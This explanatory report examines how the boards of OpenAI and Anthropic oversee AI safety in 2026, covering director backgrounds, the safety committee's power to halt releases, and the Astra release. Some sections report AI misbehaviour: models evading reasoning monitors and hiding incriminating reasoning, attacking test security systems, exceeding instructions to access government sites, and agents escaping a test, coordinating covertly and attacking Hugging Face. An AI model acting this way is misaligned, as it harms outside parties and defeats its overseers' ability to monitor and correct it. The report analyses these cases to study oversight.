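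These appointments don't prove that either company cares less about safety. Both companies became much larger, and stock exchanges require listed companies to have directors who can scrutinise their accounts. Some of the new directors have relevant experience with risk. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, Narasimhan's company must satisfy regulators before it can sell a drug, and Nakasone knows how foreign governments steal secrets.

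Outside jobs can also create conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Nubank and BNY are both customers large enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website. A customer may want new models quickly, though a bank also has much to lose if an AI agent damages its systems.

At OpenAI, AI expertise has returned in a limited form. Kolter and Christiano both sit on the SSC, but neither has a vote on the company's board, and none of its nine voting directors has a background mainly in AI safety or research. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as SSC members alongside Kolter, so the two researchers have only a few colleagues to persuade on the committee. OpenAI may therefore have put its experts where they have the most influence over individual models but the least over strategy, budgets and the choice of chief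 executive.

### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked for the U.S. government's AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

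In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

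Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement will supply more and better researchers for the next one. If that feedback is strong enough, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also warns that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Very fast progress would leave little time to notice and correct this. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates.

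He has a role in government while helping to oversee a company that the government tests, though sources differ on what that role is. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests leading companies' models, and says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a government safety office under the Commerce Department.

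The recusal prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, Christiano judging OpenAI's models for the government. It also deprives the government of his help with evaluations, one of the things he knows best. It is unclear how far "OpenAI-related" extends, since advice on an industry-wide testing standard would affect OpenAI even if nobody mentioned the company. Financial News described a wider suspicion that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, and cited Anthropic's appointment of Liddell as another example.

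Some AI safety researchers worried more about whether Christiano would speak freely. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with less integrity. Another participant replied that it could be useful for some thoughtful people to speak less freely in public in order to influence powerful institutions, while others stayed independent.

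The discussion also covered a non-disparagement agreement that Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned publicly. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement, but said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none, so the company had no stake of his to threaten. One commenter who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable.

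Two months later Christiano gave some evidence of his independence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Christiano had urged AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He thought that better security would take at least months, and that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. His estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year had risen to nearer 10% than 1%.

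He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people shared his view. Still, a director was publicly asking the company he helps oversee to suspend some of its central work, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that joining would silence him. It is unclear whether he can persuade his colleagues. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say what anyone there thought of the idea.

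### The criticism of OpenAI's all-male board

The board that took over in November 2023 consisted of three white men. Toner and McCauley, the only women on the old board, had left. Thorbecke reported in *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives* that two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to the company urging it to diversify quickly. They linked the industry's lack of diversity to bias in its products.

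Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to study harms from AI, argued that the people overseeing systems that affect hiring, insurance and mortgages should reflect the communities those systems affect. She also warned that a board seat without decision-making power was tokenism. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, wanted OpenAI to look outside the technology industry for directors, perhaps to a working artist. Both were mainly concerned with fairness and with whose interests a company considers.

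Corporate governance specialists objected instead that similar people make worse decisions. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) quoted recruiters who thought the board was too small and knew too little about AI, law and cybersecurity. One of them, Patricia Lenkov, wanted more voices to reduce groupthink, but also thought the board must declare its "unequivocal support" for Altman. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice, because a director with a different outlook is useful only if they may sometimes oppose the chief executive.

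Taylor responded that he, Summers and D'Angelo strongly believed diversity was essential and were committed to forming a diverse board. Altman called building a board of diverse perspectives "extremely important". Three of the next four people to take seats were women, but the six directors appointed since March 2024 have all been men:

| OpenAI's board | Women | All directors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
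| Before the dismissal | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Late November 2023 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| March 2024 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Foundation board, late 2026 | 2 | 11 | 18% |

OpenAI's board has become more varied in other ways. Ogunlesi was born in Lagos, Vélez is Colombian, and the directors now include a doctor, a general and a lawyer. The board now has much of the professional variety that the recruiters wanted. It has done less to address Mitchell's and Buolamwini's criticism, because the new directors are mostly leaders of large institutions and none is there to represent artists, workers or people denied loans by an algorithm. Anthropic's trust has had only male trustees since Bahl left.

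### Women directors and medical recalls

Too few companies build the most capable AI systems for researchers to compare their boards statistically. Medical product makers are a closer parallel to AI companies than most other businesses are, because they often have to decide whether to act on a possible danger before they fully understand it.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by 92 publicly traded companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. For the most severe defects, companies with women on the board took 28 days less to decide on a recall after learning of the problem than companies with all-male boards. This was a 35% reduction, which implies about 52 days rather than 80. For minor defects, where managers have more discretion, companies with women directors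 made 120% more recalls, or about 12 more per company.

Twenty-eight days matter if a faulty device can kill. The result for minor defects is more ambiguous, because extra recalls could mean that a company was more cautious or that it sold more faulty products. Together, the two results make caution the more plausible explanation.

The harder problem is selection, because companies do not choose their directors at random. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 careful companies recall a dangerous product after 50 days and 50 careless ones after 110, and that directors have no influence on the timing. Forty of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones have a woman on the board. The companies with women on the board would then average 70 days and the all-male ones 95. This 25-day gap would look much like the real finding, even though the women had not caused any of it.

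Researchers can adjust for measurable differences such as a company's size, but they can't easily adjust for a habit of taking complaints seriously, which might both speed up recalls and attract women to the board. Managers presumably handle most minor recalls without asking the directors, which makes it more likely that some of the difference came from the companies rather than their directors.

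Women directors could plausibly affect safety decisions by monitoring management more closely. *Women in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Governance and Performance* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), a study of nearly 2,000 American companies, found that women attended board meetings more reliably than men and more often joined the committees that monitor management. More diverse boards were also more likely to replace a chief executive after poor stock returns. Directors who attend meetings and ask questions may hear about a defect sooner, whatever their attitude to risk.

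### What happens when researchers correct for selection

Studies of business risk give less reason to expect that women make boards more cautious. *Women on Board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) found no evidence that women directors reduced risk at American companies, measured by share price volatility, after accounting for lasting differences between companies and for the possibility that a company's risk affects whom it appoints. A simple comparison without these adjustments had suggested that companies with more women directors had less volatile share prices.

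In *Executive Board Composition and Bank Risk Taking*, Berger, Kick and Schaeck (2014) even found an effect in the opposite direction. They studied German banks and used retirements to isolate management changes that were not meant to alter a bank's strategy. Banks took more risk after the share of women in their management teams rose, and less after the share of executives with doctorates rose. They suggested that the women's shorter experience might explain the first result. The study covered executives, not outside directors, so it bears only indirectly on boards.

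Norway provided something closer to an experiment when it required public companies to fill at least 40% of board seats with each sex. *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2013) compared the affected companies with similar ones that the law did not cover. The affected companies laid off fewer workers, and their short-term profits fell as labour costs rose. Because the law forced the change, the result can't be due to careful companies choosing to appoint more women. A board's composition can therefore change how a company weighs profit against its workers. But the new directors were also younger and less experienced than the men they joined, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from their sex.

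The recall study and the research on business risk may both be right. A quick recall protects patients, whereas share-price volatility mostly affects investors, and a director could care much more about one than the other. The Norwegian evidence fits that interpretation, though nobody has tested it on decisions like releasing an AI model.

### Experts on bank boards

The usual advice to AI companies is to appoint directors who understand AI. Banking shows why this might not make a board more cautious.

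Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, as measured from either balance sheets or share prices. They performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers found that the pattern was not explained by powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve their plans.

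They concluded that the experts had probably supported the additional risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while creditors and taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails. An expert director who is loyal to shareholders may therefore judge better than an amateur how much risk is worth taking for them. The equivalent danger at an AI company is a director who understands the technology well enough to help the company move faster.

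Other evidence favours expertise. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks and found that banks whose directors had less financial and management experience lost more in the crisis. Many of the weaker boards belonged to state-owned banks, which often appointed politicians, so ownership may account for some of the difference. It is also possible that German directors failed to understand complicated American investments while American directors understood the risks and accepted them.

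It may matter more whether the expert's job is to limit risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored how strong risk management was at about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. Four of the six parts of the score concerned the chief risk officer, including whether the bank had one and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with banking experience and whether it met more often than was usual at other banks. Banks with higher scores later had smaller extreme losses on their stock, and those with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

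This study is better evidence about executives with authority than about risk committees, although it is sometimes cited in support of the committees. A bank could score well largely because its risk officer was senior and well paid. Banks that were already cautious may also have chosen to pay their risk officers well, although the researchers tried to control for lasting differences between banks.

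After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American banks above a certain size to have a risk committee. Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and Ye (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that establishing one did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committee's purpose is to help a bank take the amount of risk it wants, which may not be small. If so, an expert committee makes a board better at pursuing its existing aims. OpenAI's SSC differs from a bank's committee because its members must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests and it can halt a release.

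### Applying the research to AI companies

Selection is probably an even greater problem at AI companies than at banks. OpenAI appointed its bankers while preparing for a possible flotation. It appointed Christiano seven weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face and shortly before a legal deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. If its releases become more cautious, the cause might be Christiano, but it might also be lawsuits, frightened employees or the attorneys general. If a later model causes harm, critics may blame the bankers for a decision that executives might have made under any board.

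Outcomes are also harder to measure at AI companies. The recall study covered thousands of dated decisions, and bank researchers can look up loan losses. AI companies do not publish when their executives first learned of a dangerous ability, and nobody can yet count the disasters that a delay prevented. The worst disasters have never happened, so researchers could learn little from even perfect records about which boards prevent them.

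The OpenAI board's vote to dismiss Altman is a small test of whether directors' careers predict their decisions. Of the four directors whose careers were mainly in technology business, the two independents, D'Angelo and McCauley, voted for dismissal, while the two who ran the company, Altman and Brockman, did not. A director's position in the company predicted the vote better than a career in AI did, although Sutskever, an employee, joined the independents.

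The boards' records on releases also fit poorly with the view that directors' backgrounds decide how a board handles safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were directors, and that board is not publicly known to have stopped a model. Under a later board with far more members from finance and government, the SSC has formally asked for delays twice, according to Kolter. This comparison cannot show that directors from finance and government are more careful than safety researchers, because the newer models were more dangerous and the committee had a specific job and the authority to do it.

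## Which boards can stop a release, and when they have done so

Any board that can dismiss its chief executive can also order them to hold back a model. OpenAI also gives a committee of directors a specific power to halt releases, and the committee's chair has said under oath that the committee has delayed some releases. Anthropic's directors have more say over the company's safety policy than over individual models. At both companies, it is hard to find out whether directors changed what the company did or agreed to what executives already wanted.

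### How OpenAI's safety committee became independent

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The committee could only make recommendations on safety to the full board. Its members were Altman, other directors, and five employees who worked for him and led technical or security work, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

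OpenAI's safety committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and then recommended that it become independent. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (September 2024) that the independent committee had the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman left the committee, and a spokesperson declined to comment on his departure.

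This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it left the committee without anyone who worked on the models every day. Its members now had to ask for information that Pachocki, for example, would already have known.

### The powers in the 2025 agreement

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the committee would belong to the nonprofit, while a separate company built and sold the models. The agreement with the California Attorney General therefore required the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

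The agreement also confirmed that the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model stays below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore stop a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test, without having to show that the company broke its rules.

OpenAI's published procedure gives directors a smaller part:

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Agreement with California, October 2025 |
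|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release decision | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a designee decides | The committee has an "effective approval right" over safety-related actions |
| The committee's role | Sees the process, reviews decisions and can require reports | Oversees development and deployment; can require safeguards |
| Who can overrule the executives | The board | The committee |
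| Model that passes the thresholds | The advisory group can recommend release | The committee can still halt it |

Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since the restructuring. The framework still described a single board, although OpenAI now has two, and left out the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI has not published the contract either, so outsiders can't tell whether each release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The difference would matter most when the committee was busy or badly informed, because a committee that had not made up its mind would hold up a release only if its consent was required.

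The extent of the committee's power before a release is also unclear. The agreement gives the committee oversight of model development, and pausing a dangerous training run could count as a safeguard. But the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release, and an AI system can do damage while the company is still training or testing it.

The agreement gives the committee some protection from the rest of the Foundation's board. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and disputes about the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. Abolishing the power to halt releases would probably breach the agreement, which says the committee will keep it.

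The committee's members have less protection. Only the chair must stay off the company's board, though he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. D'Angelo and Nakasone sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The agreement does not appear to stop the Foundation's directors, most of whom also govern the company, from replacing committee members who halt a release that the other directors want. There is no sign that they have done so, but a committee member would know that they could.

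### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter added that the committee had "many other times" asked for information or data before its final review, and that this had also ended up delaying a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

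Kolter's testimony is the best direct evidence that directors of a leading AI company have delayed releases. He was under oath and in a position to know. He also had a reason to present the committee favourably, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission and the committee is one of the company's main answers to that charge. Still, inventing a formal request would be risky, because other people would remember whether one was made.

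Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee examines at least some models as a regular step before release, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires. The requests for data may matter as much as the formal requests. A director can ask for another test result without accusing the chief executive of recklessness, and the answer may expose a problem that the company then has to fix. But a request can also delay a model without making it safer, if the company only has to finish some paperwork.

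The committee depends heavily on the company's staff for those answers. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, doing work that ranges from building safeguards to writing rules for model behavior. The committee's few part-time directors must decide which parts of that work to question.

Kolter's public testimony leaves out most of what outsiders need to judge the two formal delays. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, when, why or for how long, so both delays could have happened before the 2025 agreement. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public".

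The lack of pushback has several possible explanations. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or they may have had doubts about the same models. The delays may also have done the company little harm, since waiting four days when no competitor is about to launch is much easier than waiting three months while customers leave. Until OpenAI says more, outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever prevailed over strong opposition from the company.

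### Why counting delays can mislead

The number of delays is a poor measure of a committee's influence. Suppose five of a company's models have serious problems. The executives notice the problems in four of them and postpone those releases, and the committee agrees each time. The executives want to release the fifth, but the committee makes them wait. The public sees five delays, of which the committee caused one.

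If the executives expect difficult questions and fix all five models before the committee sees them, the committee never delays a release, but the company is more careful because the committee exists.

Kolter's two formal requests probably resemble the fifth model in the first example more than the other four, because directors would have little reason to request a delay that executives had already chosen. This inference would be stronger if anyone had published the company's original launch dates.

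### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

Much more is public about Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

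OpenAI had already slowed down by then. After other models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.) The warning about Astra came while OpenAI was still tightening its security:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announces that it cannot rule out a critical rating, and pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security requirements |
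| August 18 | Reveals the two-week pause and says that its largest planned training run remains on hold |
| August 28 | Restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | Confirms the critical rating and judges Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Releases Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected users |

The first of these decisions happened very quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had reached its conclusion only the night before. The committee could have held an emergency call, but employees and executives were more likely following the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, which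 suggests that the government had not ordered the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki said the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its new models could do.

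A company that cared only about profit might have paused too. State attorneys general were demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the July attack, and a second escape would have been a legal disaster. The decision to pause is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders put the mission or avoiding legal exposure first.

### Did Astra meet OpenAI's own standard?

Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI rated Astra critical first and then worked out the safeguards under pressure. OpenAI had written in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the critical level, because it did not yet contain safeguards for such models. OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise the framework, and released Astra 16 days later.

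On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written a standard for critical models. Instead, it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls and paused work that did not meet them. The framework can defensibly be read to allow this, since it does not say where or in how much detail OpenAI must specify the safeguards. But a company that writes the standard after the model is finished has an interest in writing one that the model can meet. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) both described the necessary safeguards and declared them sufficient.

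Directors could find reasons in the test results both to approve the release and to hesitate. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

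However, Astra was harder to supervise. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, acknowledged that Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in every setting.

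So Astra seemed to behave better than its predecessor, but OpenAI had become less able to notice if it didn't. The framework has no threshold for weighing these two changes against each other. An independent committee with the power to look beyond the thresholds would be most useful for questions like this.

The committee would also have had options besides approving or stopping the launch. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received Astra first, and paying customers were to follow within days. The committee could have required a longer wait between the two stages, or an outside review of the monitoring problem before the second.

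### The committee's part in the Astra decision

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee did anything of the kind. OpenAI published four statements about Astra's safety between August 7 and September 3, and none mentions the committee or the board. But in 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, a much less dangerous model.

The committee probably reviewed Astra. Kolter had described a final review as part of its work four months earlier, and it would be strange to skip the first model with a critical rating. If the unpublished contract requires its consent, the committee must also have approved the release. But there is no public evidence that the committee asked for the August pause, extended it or tried to postpone the launch. Most likely, executives started and ended the delay, and the committee agreed both times.

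A second delay followed the same pattern. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On September 28 it held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

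The timing was commercially awkward, because Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day. But it may have been politically convenient, because AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

The Associated Press mentioned only the researchers and did not report any role for the committee or its members. Paul Christiano had joined the Foundation's board earlier that month and was publicly worried about this sort of behaviour, but the report gives no basis for crediting him.

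Kolter testified in May, so neither of these delays can be one of the two he described. The models known to have been delayed at the committee's request therefore remain unidentified, and the committee has no known connection to the two delays of identified models. OpenAI's executives have sometimes postponed a model when their own researchers objected, but there is no known case so far of them postponing a model they wanted to release because the committee refused to allow it.

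### Anthropic's board and its scaling policy

Anthropic has no committee with a comparable public power over individual releases. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, executives make these decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve a Risk Report only if it relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models.

That exception covers the argument most open to abuse, because almost any company can say that someone else would build the same thing. Its weakness is that management prepares the report. If executives argue that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough, they do not need approval from the board or the trust, even if a sceptical trustee would question those safeguards.

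Directors have a larger role when Anthropic changes the policy itself. Under the rules in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the trust, which could not block them.

Anthropic made two important changes under those rules. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. In February 2026 it made a much bigger change, giving up its commitment to pause, whatever its competitors were doing, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It introduced the Risk Reports instead. Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

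The procedure implies that the board approved both changes. The directors are therefore responsible for the changes but did not necessarily cause them, since management had to propose each one first. The directors may have demanded amendments in private or asked no questions. Neither the board nor the trust is publicly known to have opposed either change. The directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April 2026, so they could not have blocked a change on their own unless a tied vote was enough.

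The directors' orientation cannot be inferred from the approvals either. A director worried about revenue would have welcomed the end of a promise that might force Anthropic to stop selling its best model. But a director who cared only about safety could also have approved, either because they accepted the company's argument about careless rivals or because they thought a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep was worse than none.

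The trust then gained regular briefings and a say over outside reviewers in April. Its members may have asked for this in return for the looser commitment, or the new Risk Reports may have needed more scrutiny. The changes made it easier for the trustees to find out about problems, but still gave them no general power to stop a release.

OpenAI's directors can stop a model's release, but the Preparedness Framework does not require their approval for changes to the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the chief executive decides on them, unless the committee's unpublished approval right also covers such changes. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, vote on the rules and are seldom asked about individual models.

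A vote on the rules can matter more than a vote on a single release, because it affects every later release. It is also easier for executives to win, because directors considering a policy change are not judging a particular dangerous model, and the harm the old rule might have prevented is hypothetical. If directors later object to a release, executives can reply that it complies with a policy the board approved.

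## What boards are told

Directors work part-time, and most of what they learn about a model comes from people who answer to the chief executive. They depend on this information both when they vote on one model and when they vote on the policy for all of them. If nobody tells them that a release is dangerous, they will let it go ahead, whether they put the mission first or mainly fear lawsuits.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out a circularity at OpenAI. The board can overrule the chief executive on safety, but it relies on the testing team and the Safety Advisory Group to know when it should, and the chief executive controlled who belonged to both. If the testers found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

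Many serious concerns can fail to reach the directors even if nobody lies. Suppose an engineer's concern has to go through a team leader, the advisory group and the chief executive before it reaches the directors, and each passes on 80% of the serious concerns they receive. The directors would then hear about 51% of the serious concerns engineers raise. If the advisory group reported straight to the directors, they would hear about 64%.

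Caputo proposed modeling the advisory group on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders a president cannot easily remove. The board would approve the group's members, protect them from dismissal and pay for their work from money that did not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this would slow a company down. It might also make executives more careful about what they shared with the group.

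### What OpenAI's former directors learned late

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 believed that he had kept them badly informed. Helen Toner gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

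Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited the WilmerHale review, which had found that concerns about product safety did not drive Altman's dismissal. That finding did not address whether the directors had known about ChatGPT. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using technology that developers could already buy, so an executive could sincerely have thought it too minor to mention to the board. But it became the product that transformed the company. When management decides what is important enough to mention, it can leave directors uninformed through misjudgment as well as dishonesty. Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious, because directors who get a false answer have little reason to ask again.

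### The Hugging Face incident

Nobody has to have misled the directors for them to be uninformed, as the worst known safety incident at OpenAI suggests. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a hacking test at the company and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

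| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI understood |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents in separate tests leave one another messages | A team notices during May but does not grasp the significance |
| June 27 | Responders link suspicious activity to a hacking test | They advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server | Staff repair it, which also happens to erase the messages |
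| July 7 | The hacking tests resume, and the agents find another way to communicate | Staff consider the problem fixed well enough to continue |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI does not realise for about a week that its models are responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI makes the connection only after this |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | It announces that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will oversee the investigation |

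The SSC therefore knew about the attack by July 21. Nothing public shows whether anyone had told it about the messages, the June warning or the crashed server.

In May, employees could have told the board little, because the team that saw the messages did not understand them, but by June 27 they could have told it more. Employees seem to have decided on their own to continue the test, which was the kind of safety decision the SSC exists to oversee. During the attack, even a candid chief executive would have had nothing to report. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

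The directors might have learned more if they had asked for a running list of every occasion on which agents left their assigned environment. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Each incident may have looked minor to the people handling it, but the list could have revealed a pattern. As a machine learning professor, Zico Kolter might have recognised what the messages meant. This is easier to see in hindsight, though. Agents often misbehave in tests designed to provoke them, and a committee that received every odd result might have missed the important ones.

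The board's orientation probably would not have mattered here. A mission-oriented director would have wanted the June warning because the agents might hurt someone, and a commercially oriented director would have wanted it just as much because an attack could lead to investigations. A coalition of states did investigate after the attack, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company's restructuring, reports that California's attorney general did too.

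Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after a mistake involving an outside vendor left the models unconfined. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents cooperated and because staff had noticed signs of trouble early.

### Who works for the safety committee

Someone has to read the reports to notice such a pattern, but the SSC's members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and as of September it had no chief executive.

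The Foundation could easily afford investigators. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty investigators costing $1 million each would use 2% of that $1 billion.

The Foundation could also borrow staff from the company, since the agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to give it the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with this term, but the contract is secret, so the company may be providing help that outsiders cannot see. Borrowed engineers would know the systems well, but they would return to jobs under the executives whose decisions they had just examined, which is the problem Caputo identified in the Safety Advisory Group. Investigators hired by the Foundation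 itself would have less reason to fear those executives, but they would have more to learn about the systems.

A lawyer in Elon Musk's lawsuit asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. The remark may not show that, because the question was about researchers. Still, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and its job is to check whether the company is ensuring safety.

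The committee has also lost some of the people it could have asked. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved, including the Preparedness team shortly before the incident. One passage on the page implies that all four closures followed the 2025 restructuring, but details elsewhere on the page show that they took place over about two years. A closed team's work may continue, but directors have to find out again whom to ask about it.

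### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the incident independently.

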